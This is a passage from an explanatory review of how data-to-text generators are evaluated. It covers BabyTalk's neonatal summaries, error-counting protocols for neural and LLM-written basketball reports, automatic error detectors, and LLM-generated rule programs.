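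Each participant saw eight scenarios as graphs, eight as texts that clinicians had written and eight as BT-45 texts, and never saw the same scenario twice. Nobody told them that a computer had written some of the texts. They had three minutes to choose from the same kind of list of 18 actions that Law and colleagues had used. Clinicians had decided in advance which actions were appropriate in each scenario, which were inappropriate (possibly harmful) and which were neutral. The score was:

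score = appropriate actions chosen / all appropriate actions − inappropriate actions chosen / all inappropriate actions

In a scenario with two appropriate actions and 13 inappropriate ones, someone who chose one appropriate action and two inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35. A perfect score is 1, and choosing either every action or none scores zero.

The average was 0.39 for the human texts, 0.34 for BT-45 and 0.33 for the graphs. A test of all three formats together narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In separate comparisons, the human texts did significantly better than both BT-45 and the graphs, which did not differ significantly from each other. BT-45's result is respectable, because the staff used similar graphs every day and had no practice with its texts. Junior nurses seemed to gain most from the human texts, averaging 0.43 with them, 0.31 with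 graphs and 0.28 with BT-45, but the staff groups were too small and varied to establish a difference between groups.

Two features of the design affect the comparison. The markers for logged events beneath the graphs showed only events that the human texts mentioned, so people who saw a graph also benefited from the clinicians' choice of content. The three clinicians who wrote the human texts also decided which actions were appropriate. They tried to avoid interpretation, and a computer scientist recommended changes wherever a text seemed to include any. Still, a clinician who thinks that a probe needs adjusting is probably more likely to mention its odd readings. The human texts may therefore have done better partly because their writers also decided which actions were appropriate.

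The human texts' lead also depends on how the decisions are scored. It remained when van der Meulen and colleagues measured only the share of appropriate actions that people found, but disappeared when they measured the share of people's choices that were appropriate. This suggests that the human texts helped people identify more of the appropriate actions but did little to make each choice more reliable.

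### The sensor errors that BT-45 left out

The averages hide large differences between kinds of scenario. Reiter and colleagues grouped the scores by the main action each scenario called for:

| Main action needed | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
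| Adjust air pressure to the lungs (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the last five rows, BT-45 averaged 0.34 and the human texts 0.30. The top row alone accounts for about 60% of the total gap. Each row covers only three scenarios, so the small differences may be due to chance, but a fall from 0.59 to 0.22 needs an explanation.

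The scenario from 13:30 to 14:10 belongs to the top row. A probe on the baby's skin gave a blood oxygen reading of about 19 kilopascals, which is implausibly high. BT-45 correctly classified the reading as an artefact. Its rules gave artefacts low importance because artefacts give no information about the baby's condition, so the document planner left this one out. But the right response was to fix the equipment, and the bad readings were the evidence that it needed fixing.

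The clinicians' text mentions oxygen spikes as high as 19.2, carbon dioxide readings as low as 0.4, and several episodes of artefact in the oxygen saturation. BT-45's text mentions one oxygen spike, up to 14.8, and a spike in the baby's core temperature to 40.5C. It doesn't suggest that the equipment might be at fault. Someone who read only this text might worry about the baby's temperature and not check the probes.

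The same rules worked well in scenarios that called for blood pressure support, probably because the medically important events were also the ones the reader needed. The clinicians usually left artefacts out too. Gatt and Portet (2009) explain in *Text content and task performance* that the clinicians mentioned artefacts in some scenarios to draw attention to sensors that needed managing. They seem to have followed roughly the same rule as BT-45 but recognised when to make an exception.

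A check for additions would have missed this error, and a check for omissions would have caught it only if the list of required content included sensor faults. A developer who used BT-45's own importance scores to draw up that list would have left them out again. The experiment avoided this problem because its answer key listed actions to take rather than facts to mention. Including three scenarios about faulty equipment also helped. On a random sample of uneventful periods, BT-45 might have seemed nearly as good as the clinicians.

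Reiter and colleagues considered having the program first work out whether staff should attend to the baby or to the sensors, and then choose its content accordingly. They were unsure whether this was feasible or even desirable. It would turn a program that describes data into one that makes diagnoses, and a wrong diagnosis would affect the choice of every fact in the text. A simpler option, which they do not discuss, would be to end each summary with a line about the readings the program had ignored, such as "The oxygen probe gave implausible values between 13:50 and 14:10." This would make every summary a little longer, but the reader could judge whether the fault mattered.

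The same problem can arise in newer systems. Reiter warns in his textbook that many neural language models are poor at removing noise from sensor data, and suggests that a separate program might do it. Models have improved since then, but cleaning data before a model receives it is still a natural design. If the cleaning program deletes faulty readings, the model can't mention them, whatever its instructions. It would be safer for the program to label the readings as probable errors and pass them on.

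### Falling to a higher number

In BT-45's text for the same scenario, the oxygen reading suddenly decreases to 8.1 and then, two sentences later, suddenly decreases to 9.3. Participants complained that this made no sense. The data supported both statements, but the text left out a rise to 19 between the two falls, partly because the program had classified the rise as an artefact.

Reiter and colleagues call this a continuity problem, by analogy with films, where scenes shot on different days have to fit together. This shows a limitation of the omission rate, which counts each missing fact separately. The missing rise counts as one omission, but leaving it out also made two other facts hard to understand.

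A program could catch some of these cases by comparing the new value with the last one in the text before it reports a fall. If the new value is higher, the program could add the missing rise or give the starting point, as in "fell from 19 to 9.3". Here, however, either fix would present a sensor error as a real oxygen level. To make sense and be accurate, the text would have to report the rise and explain that it was probably an error, which is more or less what BT-45 should have done.

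Readers do not always notice such gaps. In the clinicians' text, the temperature measured at the baby's toe falls to 35.4C and later falls to 35.7C, and none of the participants complained. Reiter and colleagues suspect that how close the two statements are, in the text and in time, affects whether readers notice, but had not yet tested this.

Grouping events caused a similar problem with times. BT-45 gave 13:53 as the time of the three failed attempts to insert a line, which was when the first one started. That seems reasonable for a series of failures. But if the third attempt had succeeded, the program would have written that after three attempts, at 13:53, the line went in. The stored time would have been correct as the start of the series, but a reader would have taken it as the time of the successful attempt, which would really have been 14:08.

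### The same facts in separate paragraphs

Missing facts explain less of the poor results for temperature. In one scenario, BT-45 gave the baby's core temperature as 36.4C and peripheral temperature as 34.0C. In a new paragraph, it added that the peripheral temperature fell to 33.4C over the next 44 minutes. The clinicians wrote that the baby "is warm centrally" but the peripheral temperature drifted down from 34C to 33.3C.

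Reiter and colleagues consider the information in the two versions quite similar, so counting omissions would show little difference between them. The clinicians' sentence compares the two temperatures, while BT-45's text leaves the comparison to the reader. Across all 24 scenarios, only three paragraphs in the human texts mentioned one temperature without the other, compared with 18 in BT-45's. The clinicians organised their texts by body system, whereas BT-45's planner organised mainly by importance and cause, and grouped related measurements only where that order allowed.

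The program also had trouble with slow changes, such as those in temperature, because it was better at detecting patterns that lasted seconds than ones that lasted minutes. Not every fault in its texts was an omission. In the example scenario, the clinicians wrote that heart rate rose steadily from 140 to 165, but BT-45 reported that it stayed at around 151. That is close to the middle of the clinicians' range, but "stayed" is wrong if the rate was rising throughout.

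In the scenarios where no action was needed, BT-45 scored 0.43 against 0.61 for the human texts. Its rules for scoring events were not much use here because there were few events to score. The reader needed to know that the baby was stable throughout, but BT-45 was poor at summarising a whole period. Gatt and Portet (2010) point out in *Textual Properties and Task Based Evaluation* that "no action" was one option in a list where some of the other actions were also appropriate or at least harmless, which may also have confused some participants.

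Two discourse analysts compared some of the texts and concluded that the human-written ones had much better narrative structure. The human texts connected related events into a coherent whole, while BT-45's texts did not even have a conclusion. Many of the project's medical collaborators had made a similar complaint about graphs, which they thought lacked the story about the baby that they had found in written notes years earlier.

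### Would copying the clinicians' choices have helped?

Reiter and colleagues tried to estimate the quality of a summary by checking how many of its events a human summary also mentions. They used MASI, a measure of agreement between two sets. MASI divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one, then multiplies the result by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, and 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks. Sets with nothing in common score zero.

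For example, suppose a clinician's summary contains 12 events, BT-45's contains 10, and 6 are in both. The two summaries contain 16 different events, so the share is 6/16, or 0.375, and the MASI score is a third of that, 0.125. If all 10 of BT-45's events were among the clinician's 12, the score would be 10/12 × 2/3, or about 0.56.

The average score for the 24 pairs of texts was 0.21. Reiter and colleagues call this low and conclude that BT-45 and the clinicians chose different content. The texts clearly differed, but the score doesn't show by how much, because the multiplier lowers most scores. On the standard definition, an average score of 0.21 could mean that the paired texts shared anywhere from 21% to 63% of their events on average.

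Agreement with the clinicians on which events to include did not predict the quality of decisions. When BT-45's choice of events was closer to theirs, its decision scores were not significantly closer. One reason may be that MASI gives every event the same weight, so a text could score well by matching the clinicians on nine routine events while missing the one that showed a probe had come loose.

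Gatt and Portet tried several other measures on the 21 scenarios that called for some action. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases two texts share, did not predict decisions. Another measure compared the structure of the texts by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. The original paper was inconsistent about whether structure predicted decisions, and this later analysis found no significant relationship. The correlation was 0.36, but with 21 scenarios it had to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

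The human texts mentioned more events than BT-45's, and their lead in decision quality tended to be larger in scenarios where they mentioned more extra events. Among BT-45's texts, however, those with more events were followed by worse decisions. Gatt and Portet suggest that some of these events were unimportant or irrelevant, but the scenarios with more events may also have been harder. Readers made fewer inappropriate choices with BT-45 texts that stated more of the links between events, such as which came first or what caused what.

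The most promising measure assessed relevance by using the program's ontology to link events to actions through the body systems they concern, so a fall in oxygen saturation counted as relevant to adjusting a ventilator. It gave more weight to drastic events and to actions that were frequent in a log of 43,889 from a neonatal unit. Readers tended to choose a larger share of appropriate actions when a text had more content relevant to those actions, with a correlation of 0.60 for the human texts and 0.70 for BT-45's.

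These correlations are strong, but the measure did not significantly predict the overall decision score, and an earlier, simpler version had explained almost none of the difference between human and BT-45 texts. The scenarios could also produce part of the correlation. If more of the 18 actions are appropriate in a scenario, more of any text will count as relevant to them, and a larger share of anyone's choices will be appropriate, whatever they read.

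None of these cheaper measures could replace the experiment. In lecture slides, Reiter describes tests of this kind as the most respected way to evaluate a text generator, especially outside the field, but also as very expensive and time-consuming. The BT-45 experiment required every junior and senior doctor on a large unit, and someone had to cover for them. Each test also evaluates only one system, so a developer who changed BT-45's importance rules would, strictly speaking, have to repeat the experiment.

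### Nurses read about their own patients

The next BabyTalk system to go before hospital staff covered a longer period but had an easier test. BT-Nurse summarised a nurse's 12-hour shift using only the electronic patient record. Hunter, Freer and colleagues, in *BT-Nurse*, describe a two-month trial in the same Edinburgh unit. Near the end of selected shifts, the program produced a summary at the cot-side in under a minute. The nurse who was leaving, the nurse who was arriving or both then rated it. In all, 54 nurses gave ratings in 165 trials, using 148 summaries of 31 babies:

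| The summary was | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Accurate | 70% | 24% | 5% |
| Helpful | 59% | 33% | 8% |

Nurses agreed that the summary was accurate in 70% of the 165 trials, were neutral in 40 trials, and disagreed in only nine. Seven of those nine ratings came from outgoing nurses, who had just spent a shift with the baby and were probably better placed to spot mistakes. However, the difference between outgoing and incoming nurses was not statistically significant.

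Even so, nine is more than one might expect from a program that could state only what its rules derived from the record. The nurses' comments help explain why. The researchers split them into 237 points, 46 of which concerned incorrect content. Most of these errors came from bugs. In one case, the program misread a database table and listed problems as current that staff had already resolved. Such a statement is an addition, even though no neural network was involved. Other errors were in the record itself, so the summary was faithful to it but false, and better writing rules would not have helped.

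The program also had to fill gaps. If nobody had entered when a baby was intubated (given a breathing tube), it estimated the time from the hourly ventilation records. It picked out some facts by searching typed notes for keywords. Either step could introduce an error that looked like any other fact in the finished text. A later account by Hunter, Freer and colleagues (2012), *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*, reports that data the hospital had recorded mainly to display to staff was difficult to work with. A program needs a rule to infer what a nurse could often guess from a blank field on a screen.

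Of the 237 points, 109 were about missing content, far more than were about incorrect content, and only 11 were about the language. Many of the 109 concerned content the developers had not tried to include. For example, the program covered only two of ten body systems (breathing, and the heart and circulation) and had nothing on nutrition. Even without those comments, requests for more content were much more common than requests for less. By contrast, the Weathernews forecasters had cut words more often than they added them.

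One nurse wrote that a baby was very small and that the summary should have given the size of its breathing tube, which was 2.0. BT-Nurse never reported tube size because it is not usually important. The case resembles the small wind shifts that mattered only to a rig crew burning off gas, but SumTime-Mousam had no data on the crew's plans. BT-Nurse probably had the baby's weight and tube size, since patient records usually contain them, so a rule could have reported tube size for very small babies. Someone had to think of that exception first, and in this case a nurse who knew the baby did.

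Most readers of a shift summary would be less able to notice what it omits. Hunter and colleagues expected such summaries to be useful at handover, when the outgoing nurse may forget to mention something and the incoming nurse has to find it in the data. If the summary omits the same thing, an incoming nurse who relies on it cannot tell. In the trial, incoming nurses had also heard a spoken handover and could consult the charts, so their ratings do not show how well the summary would work for someone who had neither.

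## Basketball reports: counting errors after the rules were dropped

Most of the incorrect content in BT-Nurse's summaries came from bugs, which a developer could trace to a particular rule and fix. An end-to-end neural network has no such rules. In 2017 researchers began testing these networks on longer texts and more complex data than before. The networks had to write a report of about 300 words on a basketball game from its box score, the table of player and team statistics. The reports read well but had about 20 factual errors each. Researchers at Aberdeen developed a protocol for counting the errors by hand, and later studies of language models have adapted it. The protocol covers many kinds of false statement but not omissions.

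### Why the networks wrote about the next game

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection of box scores paired with reports that people wrote for fantasy basketball fans. According to *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (Iso, Uehara and colleagues, 2019), the average game in a revised version had 644 data records and a report of 384 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so the writer had to leave out most of the data.

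The writers also added facts that were not in the box score. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) reprints a report on Orlando's win over Detroit in November 2014. The report gives Nikola Vučević's 25 points and 14 rebounds, which are in the box score. It also says that Orlando had won three of its last four games and would play the Los Angeles Clippers at home on Wednesday, which the writer must have known from another source.

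During training, a network receives the box score and learns to predict the human report word by word, with no labels showing which words came from the table. Human reports usually end with the next opponent and the day of the game, so the network learns to end its own reports that way. Its input doesn't include a schedule, so it fills in a plausible team and day, which may be wrong. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) identified such unsupported content in the human reports as a major obstacle to learning to write accurate ones.

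The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, analysed 60 reports by three networks and found that wrong names rose sharply in the last sentence, which was usually about the next game. Of the 317 wrong names, 290 were teams or days of the week. The data had no field for the next opponent, and a developer writing a rule for this sentence would have discovered this when specifying which field to use.

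Missing data does not explain all the errors. The networks often miscopied numbers that were in the table. They also got simple calculations wrong, such as adding two quarters to get a half-time score. In the same 60 reports, they misused "double-double" 23 times. The term means that a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. That definition is easy to write as a rule, but the networks apparently had trouble learning it from examples.

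### Three annotators and six kinds of error

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, wanted an error count reliable enough to test cheaper methods against. They first needed annotators who knew basketball, so they advertised on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave 18 candidates a report with known errors, and a candidate had to find at least 70% of the errors to pass. Ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed, three of whom did the main task.

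Each annotator then works through every report alone, looks up the facts on basketball websites, and marks each error with a category and a correction. Most of the examples below come from a report that the paper uses as an illustration, about a Memphis Grizzlies win over the Phoenix Suns. The last column gives the number of errors in the 21 reports of the main study.

| Category | Example | Problem | Errors found |
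|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The Grizzlies led 59-42 at half-time | They trailed 46-52 | 184 |
| Name | The game was on Monday | It was on Wednesday | 105 |
| Word | Marc Gasol's 18 points were "leading the Grizzlies" | Mike Conley scored 24 | 80 |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", after a sentence about the Grizzlies | Thomas played for the Suns | 19 |
| Not checkable | Thomas's average for the season so far | Sources do not list it | 6 |
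| Other | A phrase that makes no sense | | 3 |

No two annotators agreed on the category of another 21 errors. The context category covers statements that are literally true but misleading, like the earlier example of the baby who vomited after a dose of morphine.

Annotators can sometimes correct a sentence in more than one way. If a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those were Solomon Hill's figures, an annotator could mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. The instructions are to choose the version with fewer errors, but this is not always easy. One sentence gave statistics for "Dwyane Dragic", a mix of two players' names. Two annotators found seven errors in the sentence and the third found nine.

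Finally, a researcher compares the three sets of marks and keeps the errors that a majority of the annotators found. Each annotator took about 25 minutes per report and earned $8 for it. With Amazon's fees, this came to about $30 per report, plus half an hour of the researcher's time. Using five annotators instead of three raised the cost without changing the results much.

Thomson and colleagues later applied the protocol to 90 reports and had four people recheck every error on which the annotators had not fully agreed. The checkers rejected or were split on only 37 of the 1,836 errors in the list, so nearly all the listed errors are real. It is harder to tell how many errors are missing. Each annotator found between 82% and 87% of the listed errors, but the list includes only errors that at least two annotators marked. Because it leaves out errors that only one annotator or none noticed,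 each annotator probably found a smaller share of all the errors in the reports.

### False, or only missing from the data?

The annotators marked statements that were false in the real world, not true statements that the data didn't support. For example, a correct statement that the Suns will play their next game in Boston does not count as an error, even if the network generated it without schedule data.

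Thomson and Reiter's main argument for this standard is that good summaries include inferences that are very likely but not certain. If the data show that the Grizzlies played at home, the game was almost certainly in Memphis, although the league occasionally plays games abroad. A strict comparison with the data would always count "in Memphis" as an error, while annotators following the protocol mark it only when it is wrong. The standard is also easier to apply, because annotators who follow basketball already know many of the facts and don't need to find out what data each system had. Thomson and colleagues add that it is almost impossible to specify the data of a program that draws on the whole internet.

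On the other hand, a lucky guess comes from the same fault as an unlucky one, and a developer would want to know about both. Thomson and Reiter wrote in 2021 that a system should avoid sentences about information it does not have. For the networks they studied, counting lucky guesses as errors would probably have changed the total little, because the networks usually guessed wrong.

It matters more for language models, which can add true details they learned in training, such as the year of the London mayoral election. A model might also correct errors in the data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this with small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. They made a false version of each set by swapping in other names, dates and places, and asked nine open-weight models to put the facts into sentences.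 Another model, Kimi K3, scored the sentences for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

The two largest models averaged 4.94 when the facts were true and 4.92 when they were false, so their text nearly always matched the data. In one exception, the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is correct. Under Thomson and Reiter's standard, 1620 is right and 2013 would have been an error. But a company that has just updated its price list does not want a model to write old prices from its training data. For a grounded system, it seems safer to check the text against the data and check the data separately.

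### Twenty errors in a report

The main study covered 21 reports averaging 289 words, seven from each of three networks published between 2017 and 2020. Annotators found 418 errors, or about 20 per report and 6.9 per 100 words. The newest network averaged 15 errors per report and the other two about 20 and 21, although each wrote about different games. All three predate today's general-purpose language models, so these figures don't measure how current systems perform.

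Thomson and Reiter estimated that sports stories would almost certainly need less than one error per report, and preferably 0.1, to be fit for publication. For reports that support medical decisions, they suggested less than 0.001 errors per report.

Human-written sports reports also contained errors. Thomson and colleagues took 40 human-written reports from RotoWire, planted 355 errors in them to keep annotators alert, and had the annotators check them. The annotators found 94% of the planted errors and an average of 1.58 real ones per report. Some of the real errors were slips, such as crediting a player with 43 minutes of playing time instead of 34. Others were disagreements, for example over whether a team that had won half its games was "desperate".

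The human reports also averaged 3.25 statements that the annotators could not check, compared with about one in the networks' reports. Thomson and colleagues think the human writers had first-hand information and knew the teams' history, so many of these statements may be true. In the networks' reports, such statements were almost always false because the networks generated them without supporting data.

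### Programs that look for errors

Researchers already had an automatic check for these reports, which extracted facts from the text and looked them up in the box score. Some networks scored over 90% on it. When Thomson and Reiter compared its results with their annotators' in 2020, it found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it could not detect any other kind. The check could recognise only facts in the same form as the data, so it could handle "Solomon Hill scored 30 points" but would have trouble with "Solomon Hill posted a double-double".

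In 2021 they invited other researchers to do better. Four teams received 60 annotated reports to develop their methods on, and Thomson and Reiter then tested the methods on 30 more, which contained 622 errors. Recall is the share of these errors that a method found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that were real:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one person | 84% | 88% |
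| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, program only | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

Laval's program highlighted possible errors, and a human annotator accepted or rejected them and added others. This process was much quicker than the full protocol and needed only one annotator. Eurecom's method turned claims in the text into queries to the game data, and covered only number errors and simple word errors. The Japanese team used rules for names and words and a trained classifier for numbers. It was the only team to consult the human reports as well as the data.

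Hand-written rules had gone out of fashion for writing the reports, but they were still useful for finding errors. The best fully automatic method, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used a rule-based generator to write true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the report, it selected the true sentences closest in meaning, and a trained language model compared them with the report's sentence and marked the errors.

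This method would have missed about six of the 21 errors in an average report and raised about five false alarms. It found over three quarters of the number errors and exactly three quarters of the name errors, but only half of the word errors. Neither it nor any of the other automatic methods found any context errors. The method examined each sentence separately, so it could not have noticed that the previous sentence was about the other team.

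All the automatic methods missed the same 84 errors. Of these, 27 were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 involved comparing teams, as in a claim that one team was "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". In 14 cases, the report called someone the "only other" player on the team to reach double figures. To check this, a program has to work out which players reached double figures and whether the report has already mentioned all the rest. Of the remaining errors, 11 required data from other games to check and 6 described groups of players. Thomson and Reiter expected such errors to become a larger share of the total as networks got better at copying simple facts.

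Finding errors without a table to check against is still hard for much newer models. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) created test cases based on mistakes that newspapers had corrected. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 52% at picking out the wrong words. It might do much better with a box score to consult.

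### The same game in three formats

By 2024, researchers were asking general-purpose language models to write from data without special training. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) gave three small open models newly collected data on weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and general facts. Their annotators judged the texts against the data, so the claim that a phone was made in Finland counted as an error if the data didn't mention where it was made. Between 76% and 86% of each open model's texts had at least one error, compared with 61% of GPT-3.5's.

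GPT-4 also marked errors in the same texts. GPT-4 and the human annotators each marked about 21% of the words, but both marked the same word in only 6% of cases. They agreed much more about which kinds of data were difficult for the models. An automatic judge may therefore be useful for comparing tasks but unreliable for correcting a particular sentence.

The models are long out of date, but some of Kasner and Dušek's practical advice is still sensible. When the data gave no units, the models guessed them. The models also tended to mention any field they received, including file names and timestamps, so the researchers removed irrelevant fields in advance. This means a person again does part of the content selection. When Kasner and Dušek gave the models a sample text as a guide, the models used names from the sample in texts about something else.

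Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, measured how much the format of the data affects errors. They took 30 NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025 and used the play-by-play record, which lists more than 450 events per game. Two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, wrote a report on each game from each of three formats:

- the original log, with short descriptions such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft";
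- a table with one row per play and separate columns for the player, action, distance, score and so on;
- JSON, a format that labels every value and groups related ones, so that the player, the action and the score each sit under their own heading within a play.

This produced 180 reports, in which the researchers found 3,312 errors.

| Input | Length in tokens | Llama, errors per 100 words | Qwen, errors per 100 words |
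|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen but required five or six times as many input tokens. The table achieved most of the improvement with about twice as many tokens as the log. Even with JSON, a 450-word report would have nearly ten errors.

The conversion changed the information as well as the layout. The log abbreviated first names, and with this input Qwen wrote about Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood in a game between two teams that neither played for. The table and the JSON gave full names, so some of the drop in errors from the log to the other formats may come from better information. Those two formats were built from the same fields, so the smaller difference between them is better evidence that layout matters.

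Knowledge the models had absorbed in training probably caused some of the errors. Both models credited LeBron James with baskets that a less famous teammate had scored. The researchers describe this as an infrequent bias towards star players. It occurred even with a prompt to rely strictly on the data.

These rates cannot safely be taken to show how language models compare with the old networks, which made 6.9 errors per 100 words in 2020. The language models' rate was no lower than that when they were given the log, and about a third of it when they were given JSON, but the tasks and the counting methods differed. The old networks summarised a box score, while the language models had to follow hundreds of events in order and describe the key moments of each quarter. In 2020 an error counted only if a majority of three annotators agreed on it, whereas in 2025 one of the researchers annotated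 all 180 reports and a second person checked only nine of them. The 2025 study also counted opinions such as "pivotal moment" as a separate category of error, and the two annotators agreed on these in only 31% of cases. A fair comparison would need both kinds of system to write about the same games from the same data, with the same people checking the results.

Wrong numbers accounted for 44% of the errors in 2020 but only about 24% of Qwen's. Qwen's most common errors were wrong descriptions of events, such as a claim that a basket tied the game when it only reduced the lead. Thomson and Reiter had predicted roughly this shift, although Llama still made more number errors than any other kind. Llama gave 8 to 12 figures per quarter and Qwen gave 5 or 6, so Llama had more chances to get one wrong.

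### Results from 2026

No comparable count seems to exist for basketball reports by models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from easier tasks. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) tested newer models on Kasner and Dušek's data and used GPT-5.1 to count the errors. On ice hockey, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 errors per text and Qwen3-32B averaged 0.63. On weather, where the input is about ten times as long, they averaged 0.76 and 2.53. Both models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

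Kochelka and colleagues found even fewer errors with inputs of only one to nine facts. Their two largest models added unsupported information in less than 1% of texts and left out a fact in less than 1%. Omissions were easy to count here because the models had to state every fact they received.

The choice of judge affected the results here too. Kimi K3 scored texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 points lower. With DeepSeek alone, the researchers might have concluded that models resist data they know to be false. They trusted Kimi more because its scores agreed much better with human scores on texts they had not used to tune the instructions.

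These results suggest that large models now make few errors when the input is short, but they don't show how a current model would do with an input of 450 plays.

### A short report would score well

Thomson and Reiter's protocol deliberately has no category for omissions. Thomson and colleagues treat the choice of what to include as separate from accuracy, since a 300-word text cannot state 1,000 data points. This is reasonable, but a text with few errors can still have poor coverage, as with the Formula 1 explanations.

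The Grizzlies example shows how easy it would be to get a perfect score. With every doubtful phrase removed, the text could read: "The Memphis Grizzlies defeated the Phoenix Suns 102-91 in Phoenix. Marc Gasol scored 18 points." The annotators would find no errors, but a reader would not learn that Mike Conley was the team's top scorer with 24. The original's false claim about who led the team would at least have prompted an annotator to mention Conley in the correction.

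Counting errors per 100 words still lets a system score well by choosing only the facts that are easiest to get right. Sundararajan and colleagues asked the models for exactly 450 words and four important moments from each quarter, which ruled out a two-sentence report. They did not check whether the models had picked the right moments.

Song and colleagues measured coverage by having GPT-5.1 score it from 1 to 5. In one comparison, they gave Qwen3-32B extra training on one of two collections of texts before it wrote about ice hockey. After training on short restaurant descriptions, it made no errors but scored only 2.56 for coverage. After training on texts about a wider range of subjects, it averaged 0.02 errors and scored 3.99. The first version ranks slightly higher on error count alone, but most readers would surely prefer the second.

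## Generator programs written by language models

The main objection to rule-based generators is the work of writing the rules. Developers of the neural networks that wrote basketball reports at least avoided that work. Two studies, published in 2024 and 2025, tested ways to keep the rules without most of the work. In both, a language model writes a Python program once, and the program then produces all the texts without the model.

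### What rules cost

In *What are the Problems with Rule-Based NLG?* (2022), Reiter explains what takes effort in building rule-based systems. Developers usually start from human-written texts, but most of his applied projects had no good collection of these. His teams often worked from fewer than ten examples, which clients or colleagues wrote on request, and then asked experts and users to supply what was missing. A rule for one kind of fact may be easy to write, but the text has to read well whichever facts the program selects. Ten optional facts allow 1,023 different selections, and a sports report can draw on far more.

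The rules also need maintenance, and changing one may unexpectedly break another. Weathernews kept asking for changes to SumTime-Mousam, such as support for new data sources. Reiter (2024), in *Maintaining NLG Systems*, writes that the researchers found these changes very difficult to make and eventually stopped updating the program, so Weathernews stopped using it. A hospital gave up BT-Family, another BabyTalk system, for similar reasons. Like FoG, both programs fell out of use for lack of maintenance, not because their texts were bad.

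Reiter still considers rules the best way to build some applications, because developers control exactly what the program does and can test and audit it. Maintaining rules is laborious, but it is ordinary software work. A prompt gives only partial control over a language model, and the model's varying output is hard to test. The company that runs the model may also change it without notice and break a system that used to work. *The latest/trendiest tech isnt always appropriate* (Reiter, 2024) mentions companies that tried language models for data-to-text work and went back to older methods. It doesn't name them, and models have improved a lot since, so this is weak evidence of how well current models would do. The problems of partial control and unannounced changes depend less on how good the model is.

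The effort needed to write rules depends on the task. WebNLG, a standard test, uses facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland). A program receives up to seven triples and must put them all into words. Lapalme (2020), in *RDFJSREALB*, wrote 200 templates by hand for the most frequent relations. After a few false starts on the structure, each template took him less than a minute. The test data contained 78 relations he had not covered, and the program fell back on a default template in 24% of cases, producing sentences such as "Aarhus Airport elevation above the sea level is 25.0". At his usual pace, writing templates for all 78 would have taken little more than an hour.

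WebNLG requires less work because it skips the laborious stages. The program doesn't have to find patterns or interpret data, and it doesn't have to select content, since every fact it receives belongs in the text. Both studies in which a language model wrote the rules relied mainly on WebNLG. They therefore show whether a language model can write rules for wording, but not whether it can write anything like SumTime-Mousam's threshold for wind changes or BT-45's importance scores.

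### A rule for every combination

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had Llama 3 70B write rules one at a time, each covering one combination of relations, such as birthplace with birth year. The model received a set of triples and a human-written text about them, and wrote Python code to produce the text from the triples. Software ran the code and accepted it if the output was within about five single-character edits of the human text. Otherwise, the software sent the problem back to the model for another attempt.

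This gave 3,408 rules in just under seven hours. The model then invented examples for other combinations of relations and wrote about 110,000 more rules, which hardly changed the automatic scores.

Five experts checked 75 outputs from each system. They found major additions in 13% of the program's outputs and in 7% of the texts that the same model wrote directly from a prompt. That is about ten outputs against five, so the difference could be due to chance, but the program showed no sign of being safer.

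A program that never calls a language model can still state facts missing from its input, because its rules may contain them. Suppose the triples give only Mozart's birthplace and birth year, but the human-written text calls him a composer. To match that text, a rule would need the word "composer" in its code, and the program would then output "composer" for anyone whose triples give just a birthplace and birth year. The prompt specified code that would still be correct with other names, but the check compared the output only with the original text. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of the model-generated examples contained added facts, and that some rules were wrong. They also point out that WebNLG's texts may have been in Llama's training data, which would have improved its results when it generated text directly.

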